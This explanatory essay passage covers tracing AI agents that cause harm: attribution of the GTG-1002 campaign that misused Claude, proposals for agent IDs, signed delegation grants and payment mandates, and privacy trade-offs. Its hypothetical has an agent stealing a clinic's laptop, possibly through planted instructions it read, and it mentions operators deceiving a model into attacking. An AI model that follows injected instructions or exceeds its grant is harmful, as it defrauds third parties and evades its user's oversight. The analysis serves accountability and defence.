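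- **Targets.** The victims matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party. Other governments may want the same secrets, and the comparison depends on earlier attributions being right.
- **Working hours.** The operators followed the Chinese workday, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

The third ground resembles evidence in the 2014 indictment, which described Chinese officers switching off their systems at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Anyone wanting to imitate Chinese hackers could therefore have known about this clue for more than a decade. China is also in the same time zone as Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia. Holidays are more distinctive, but China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. Anthropic said it detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and investigated for ten days, so the holiday evidence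 presumably comes from activity outside those weeks.

Together, the three grounds make a Chinese group a reasonable explanation, but they are weaker evidence of who was giving it orders. The report called the group "state-sponsored", while Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored it. Neither description would satisfy Article 8 by itself, because sponsorship could mean only money and equipment, which were not enough in the *Nicaragua* case.

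Later sources add little independent support. A letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the attribution, but cited Anthropic's report for it. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with logs of attackers using Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against governments and financial companies, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). This makes Anthropic's description of the method more believable, but the logs came from a different campaign, so they don't show who ran GTG-1002.

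### Whether companies should name states

Anthropic could see things that no government could see without its help, including the operators' prompts and the lies they told the model. A company can also speak when governments prefer silence for diplomatic reasons. Rid and Buchanan found that companies, not governments, had published the most useful and detailed attribution reports.

But a model provider sees only the part of an operation that involves its own models, and it may have interests of its own. Anthropic's report recommended using AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. In the testimony that blamed the Chinese Communist Party, Graham also urged Congress to keep advanced chips out of China. The accusation may still be right, and it was unflattering for the company to admit that criminals or spies had misused its product. But outsiders have good reason to want evidence beyond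 the company's own statements.

A false accusation could also harm people who had no part in it. Work by American and Chinese researchers, published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes disagreements over public attribution as a growing strain on relations between the two countries. A government can weigh that risk against its other interests and answer to voters for the result, but a company has no duty to do either.

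A sensible approach would be for companies to publish what they find in their logs, including indicators, methods and working hours, and to give any view about a government's role separately, with their reasons. Governments could then add intelligence that companies lack. ORF America likewise describes security firms as doing the forensic work and urges governments to provide clear evidence when they attribute an operation. The Miniduke and Icefog cases suggest that this approach need not make exposure less effective.

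### An independent attribution body

Another solution is to have somebody with no stake in the answer attribute the attack. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND report commissioned by Microsoft, proposed a global consortium to investigate major cyberattacks. According to RAND's summary, the consortium would act at the request of victims or their representatives, use a range of methods and publish its findings for public review. It would also develop shared names for attackers and shared measures of confidence.

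States would not belong to the consortium. The Internet Governance Project (2017) supports this choice and quotes the report's argument that members from across geopolitical lines would bring different perspectives and reduce political influence. If Chinese experts had helped to reach a finding against China, it would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

A consortium that excludes states would also lack their intelligence. In 1998, it would have had the digital traces from Moonlight Maze but probably not the intercepts, informants or overhead images. It would also have no power to demand evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of the organisations RAND used for comparison, enter nuclear sites under agreements that governments have signed. A private consortium would depend on victims and companies cooperating, and if those companies also funded it, critics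 would question its independence.

Such a consortium may find attacks that use AI agents easier to investigate than older kinds of hacking, because a few large providers hold many of the relevant logs. METR has already examined OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's consent. A consortium with similar access could have read Anthropic's evidence on GTG-1002 in confidence, then reported whether it justified "high confidence" without revealing how Anthropic detects misuse. In the clinic case, the consortium could confirm which company ran the agent and what its staff typed. But proof that the intelligence service gave the order would probably have to come from another country's spies, and their government might refuse to share it.

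## Giving agents identities that can be checked

An investigator could find Tom's employer much faster if agents carried identification. Several groups of researchers and companies want agents to carry IDs that strangers can check, like the number plates on cars. These proposals would help much more with finding the account behind an agent than with establishing who wanted the harm.

### What an ID would contain

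Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning roughly one conversation or agent run for one user. Existing identifiers are less precise. An API key identifies a customer to one service, but it doesn't connect what the same agent does on two services. The proposed ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. For the run that hired Tom, it might look like this:

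| Part | Invented example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | officemodel-3:7f3a91 | Shows the provider which session to open |
| System card | The developer's description of the model and its tests | Lists known weaknesses |
| Incident record | Two earlier complaints about unauthorised purchases | Suggests whether the system tends to overreach |
| Related agents | The IDs of agents that started this one, or that it started | Leads from a sub-agent back to the original |
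| Certificates | An auditor's list of the tools the agent can use | Shows what the agent could have done |
| Bound identity | A sealed reference to the contractor | Leads to a legal person |

The last row follows *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which defines identity binding as checking someone's legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name hidden from strangers and release it when there is good reason, as internet service providers do in criminal investigations.

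The provider (called the "deployer" in the 2024 paper) would usually issue the ID, because its software starts the session. But providers can't recognise every agent. If a user writes a program that combines two hosted models, each provider sees only an ordinary session.

An ID is also useless if anyone can fake it. Encrypted connections already prevent attackers from altering a genuine ID on its way to the marketplace, and a provider's digital signature would expose an ID that an attacker invented and attributed to that provider. An attacker could still attach someone else's ID to their own agent, so the provider has to tie the ID to each message the genuine agent sends.

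The links between related agents may be the most useful part. In one scenario from the 2024 paper, an agent makes scam calls through sub-agents hosted by different companies. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could use the same links to connect harmless-looking errands that separate sub-agents had arranged.

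### What people use and what they have only proposed

By mid-2026 nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. Developers mostly adapt older tools:

| Work | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user give a program limited access to an account | In wide use; a common protocol for connecting agents to tools relies on the draft of version 2.1 |
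| SPIFFE | Gives programs short-lived cryptographic identities | Available, but suited to systems that one organisation controls |
| Agent registries from Microsoft, Okta and others | Let a company approve and audit its agents | Commercial products that work poorly with one another |
| A2A | Lets agents pass tasks to each other | Version 1.0 came out in March |
| Payment protocols from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe | Show merchants who authorised a purchase, or which agent is making it | Published by the companies |
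| WIMSE, Transaction Tokens, AIMS and Web Bot Auth | Carry identity or authority between systems, or identify agents to websites | Proposals and drafts |
| FIDO's agent authenticators | Tie an agent to a user's identity | Early work |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) found that existing identity tools work well within one organisation, but less well when an agent deals with other organisations, acts hours after receiving its instructions, or serves several people at once. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins.

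Many agents use a person's own login, so the service can't tell whether Ines or her agent pressed the button. South would replace this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent presents a credential that names both itself and the user who authorized it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity but has no finished guidance yet. It published a concept paper in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the first effort to agents inside organisations. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a marketplace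 needs help with if it lets strangers' agents hire people.

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* acknowledges that services open to the public have a harder job, because they have little control over a visiting agent's identity and may mistake the agent for a person.

### A grant with limits, step by step

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a delegated credential lets a service check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

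Digital signatures make this possible. Each signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone else a public key. The signer uses the private key to sign a text, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. If even one character of the text changes, the check fails.

Suppose the marketplace had accepted only agents with signed grants. The hire would have gone like this:

1. **Grant.** Ines signs a short document that names the agent's public key. It allows the agent to hire people to collect the firm's laptops, spend up to £50 in total, and do so until Friday.
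2. **Present.** The agent sends the marketplace the grant and the job listing, and signs the request with its own private key. A thief who copies the grant can't use it without that key.
3. **Verify.** The marketplace checks both signatures, the expiry date and whether Ines has cancelled the grant. It also checks that the job is within the limits.
4. **Delegate.** If the agent passes the job to a second agent, it signs another grant with limits at least as strict as its own. The marketplace then checks every signature back to Ines.

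Here is a chain in which the office agent uses a courier agent to find a worker:

| Signer | Receiver | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Office agent | £50 | Friday |
| Office agent | Courier agent | £30 | Wednesday |

If the courier agent offers a worker £40, the marketplace refuses, even though Ines allowed £50. The strictest limit in the chain applies.

But suppose the office agent signs a £30 grant for each of two courier agents. Both chains pass every check, yet together the courier agents can spend £60. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves the money against both the individual and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential.

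Each errand in a harmful plan can be within the agent's permissions even if the errands together amount to a crime. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A marketplace that handles only one of the errands has no such history to check.

Revoking a grant is also difficult, and South calls the problem largely unsolved. Some credentials let an agent pass on a narrower version without contacting the issuer, which is fast but leaves nobody with a full list of the copies. Issuers can limit the damage with credentials that expire quickly or allow only a fixed number of uses.

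### Linking Tom's pay to an instruction

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to payments. It uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user wants an agent to buy. South describes an intent mandate, which records the general instruction, such as "find someone to collect our laptops for up to £50", and a cart mandate, which records approval of a particular purchase. AP2 is for shopping, but a marketplace could treat Tom's job as the purchase.

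*Provable Authority* explains that each mandate contains a hash of the transaction it covers. In the laptop case, the marketplace would hash the listing, including the three collection codes, and the cart mandate would contain that hash. If somebody later added a code to the listing, its hash would no longer match the one in the mandate. The protocol also returns a receipt, which Tom could use to show that he was paid for the job as the listing described it.

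The mandate covers only what went into the hash. If the agent sent Tom the codes in a chat message after he accepted the job, the mandate would still be valid but would not cover them. The marketplace would have to require the codes to be in the listing, or require a new mandate for every change to the job.

The investigator also needs to know who signed the cart mandate. For tasks the user has approved in advance, AP2 lets the agent generate the cart mandate if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the intent mandate. So Ines might never have seen the listing that her mandate was used to pay for.

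A thief could also try to reuse a mandate to pay two workers with one approval. *Provable Authority* cites an extension to AP2 that makes each mandate valid only once, even when several requests arrive together.

### What Tom, the marketplace and the investigator would learn

Tom's app might show that the poster was an AI agent acting for a verified business, and that no human had approved the listing. This would be more reliable than the labels on RentAHuman, where almost every poster counted as human. But he still wouldn't know that the third laptop belonged to a clinic. The credential describes the agent's authority to hire him, and nobody who issued it has checked who owns the laptops.

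The marketplace would know the agent's identifier, its provider, the chain of grants and the limits in force when the agent posted the job. It wouldn't need Ines's name if an intermediary held it.

With a court order, the investigator could get the names and go straight to the provider and the session, without having to guess which company to ask or plant a canary. If the provider had already deleted the transcript, the investigator would still know whose agent it was, but not what it had read.

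How much the credentials reveal about the source of the plan depends on the wording of the grant:

| What Ines's key signed | What the investigator could exclude | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| A list she had typed herself, including the clinic's code | The model, the contractor's settings and anything the agent read later as the source of the code | Ines wanted the laptop, someone used her key, or someone gave her a false list |
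| A list of the firm's two codes | An open request from Ines for the third laptop | The contractor, the model, an adversary, or Ines acting through planted text |
| "Everything that's ready" | None of the four explanations | All four |

A precise grant could also have prevented the theft. A marketplace that compared the listing with a signed list of two codes would have refused the job. But people use agents partly to avoid writing such lists, so vague grants are likely to be common.

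Even the typed list doesn't prove that Ines meant to steal anything. A valid signature proves only that somebody used her key, not who was at the keyboard, whether that person read the text, or what they hoped would happen. South suggests that the user could approve an instruction in plain language, and AI would then translate it into formal permissions. That would be convenient, but if the AI added the clinic's code while translating, Ines's approval wouldn't show that she had ever seen it.

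People who see too many approval requests approve them without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief sends login prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. An investigator should ask what appeared on Ines's screen and how many approvals she gave that day. If this approval was her fortieth, her signature is weak evidence that she knew about the third laptop.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further than most proposals by combining a biometric check of the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. This could help rule out a thief with a copied key, or someone who had secretly altered the agent's software. It couldn't rule out prompt injection, because an unaltered agent can still follow a stranger's instructions.

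Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an independent auditor who checks an agent's history for planted instructions while the agent runs, then adds a certificate to the agent's ID. A clean certificate would be some evidence that no outside adversary had planted instructions, but detectors miss some planted text. The auditor would also have to read everything the agent had read, including the shared mailbox.

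### Stolen, rented and missing credentials

If credentials become valuable, criminals will steal them. *Back to the Future* notes that many agents carry long-lived keys that work for anyone who has a copy. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Credentials that expire quickly and work only with the agent's private key would prevent many thefts. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting credentials in September.

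These measures don't help when the owner cooperates. Someone could sell access to a verified identity for £50, much as some people let criminals use their bank accounts. Chan and colleagues note that people may hesitate to lend an ID, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the reputation attached to it. That might deter a business, but probably not somebody who needs £50 and never expects to use an agent. An investigator would at least have the lender to question, though the lender might know no more about the plan than Tom did.

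False confidence in an ID could also harm innocent people. If a thief's agent used Ines's credential, she might have to prove a flaw in a system she didn't understand. The 2024 paper concludes that an ID should probably not be treated as conclusive or used as the only evidence in an investigation.

Other agents will carry no credential. A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to issue one, and a criminal won't want one. The usual response is to let services require a credential. The 2024 paper suggests IDs would be most useful for large financial transactions and contact with humans, including through crowdwork platforms. A phone company or marketplace could refuse agents without IDs, or limit how much they can do.

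Identity checks for agents work only if the service can tell which users are agents. Software that operates a browser can pass for a person, and a marketplace that asked only agents for credentials would encourage them to pose as people. It could ask every poster for identification, but then it would be checking people too. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests to a website. This helps honest agents avoid being blocked, but an agent can hide by leaving out the signature.

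### Privacy, cost and credentials that nobody reads

An ID that helps investigators trace an agent can also help others track its user. Chan and colleagues compare such IDs to cookies, the small files that let advertisers track someone across websites. The record of a long-running assistant's activity might reveal its user's health, politics and spending. Companies could use that record to refuse customers they considered risky, sometimes unfairly, and governments could force providers to reveal who used a particular agent. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers and make exiles easier to trace.

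Identity checks can be designed to reveal less. The Decentralized Identity Foundation suggests asking whether someone can prove that a request is authorised, instead of asking who they are. Tom's marketplace could learn that a verified business had approved the job without learning which one. South adds that cryptographic proofs can confirm a single fact about an agent while hiding its identity, though fitting them into existing standards is still difficult.

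To attribute harm, however, somebody has to be able to recover the name. An intermediary that held everyone's name would attract thieves, and it could keep the names secret only as far as the law allowed. Sealing them would give little protection in a country where the police can demand names without a judge's approval.

Verification also takes money and time. A large company can pay for an auditor more easily than a two-person business that wants an agent to book deliveries. For people who run their own agents, the 2024 paper suggests following the model of Let's Encrypt, which made certificates for encrypted websites easy to get by automating the process. But a cheap, automatic ID may show only that its holder controls a key. South describes this problem in existing software that lets any program register itself. Nobody links the registration to a real person or company, so there is no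 paper trail. It is therefore hard to make IDs both easy to get and useful to the police.

Paying for checks doesn't guarantee good ones. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Agent certificates could fail the same way if deployers paid whichever certifier checked the least.

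Tom is unlikely to read a chain of signatures on his phone before accepting a £30 job, so the marketplace's software would have to check it for him. Web browsers already check websites' certificates and warn people about bad ones, but a fraudulent website can have a valid certificate. If a green tick persuaded Tom to stop asking questions, the credential might make him easier to deceive. The app would help him more by stating that the poster is an AI agent and that nobody has checked who owns the laptops.

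### Registration in advance or tracing afterwards

A government could require every agent to register before it acts, or have investigators trace an agent only after it causes harm. Chocron and colleagues designed the canary protocol for tracing agents after harm, so that agents don't have to constantly disclose who runs them.

To illustrate the difference in scale, suppose people use agents for a million hires a year and investigators look into 100 of them. Registration would collect details for all million hires so that investigators could use 100. If each search of a provider's logs produced 20 false matches, as in the earlier example, tracing would lead people to read about 2,000 unrelated sessions. Software would search many more that no person would read.

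Registration works even after the deployer has switched the agent off, and it lets the investigator see at once which provider to ask to preserve its records. Tracing depends on surviving logs and a cooperative provider, and it doesn't work for agents run on private hardware. Registration would miss those agents too, unless the services they used required an ID. Neither approach identifies a deployer who uses a rented account, since both lead to the person who rented it out.

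Mandatory registration seems hard to justify for agents that summarise documents or book tables. The case is stronger for agents that hire people, because the worker takes a risk for an employer they can't identify. A marketplace could require a signed grant for those jobs, keep the name sealed until a court ordered its release, and leave other agents to be traced if something went wrong.

The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a lower rate. For example, a marketplace might limit unverified posters to three jobs a day. That could hinder a scam that needs hundreds of workers. But an unverified agent could have arranged the laptop theft within the limit, because it needed only one worker, and the investigator would again have had to start with the payment card.
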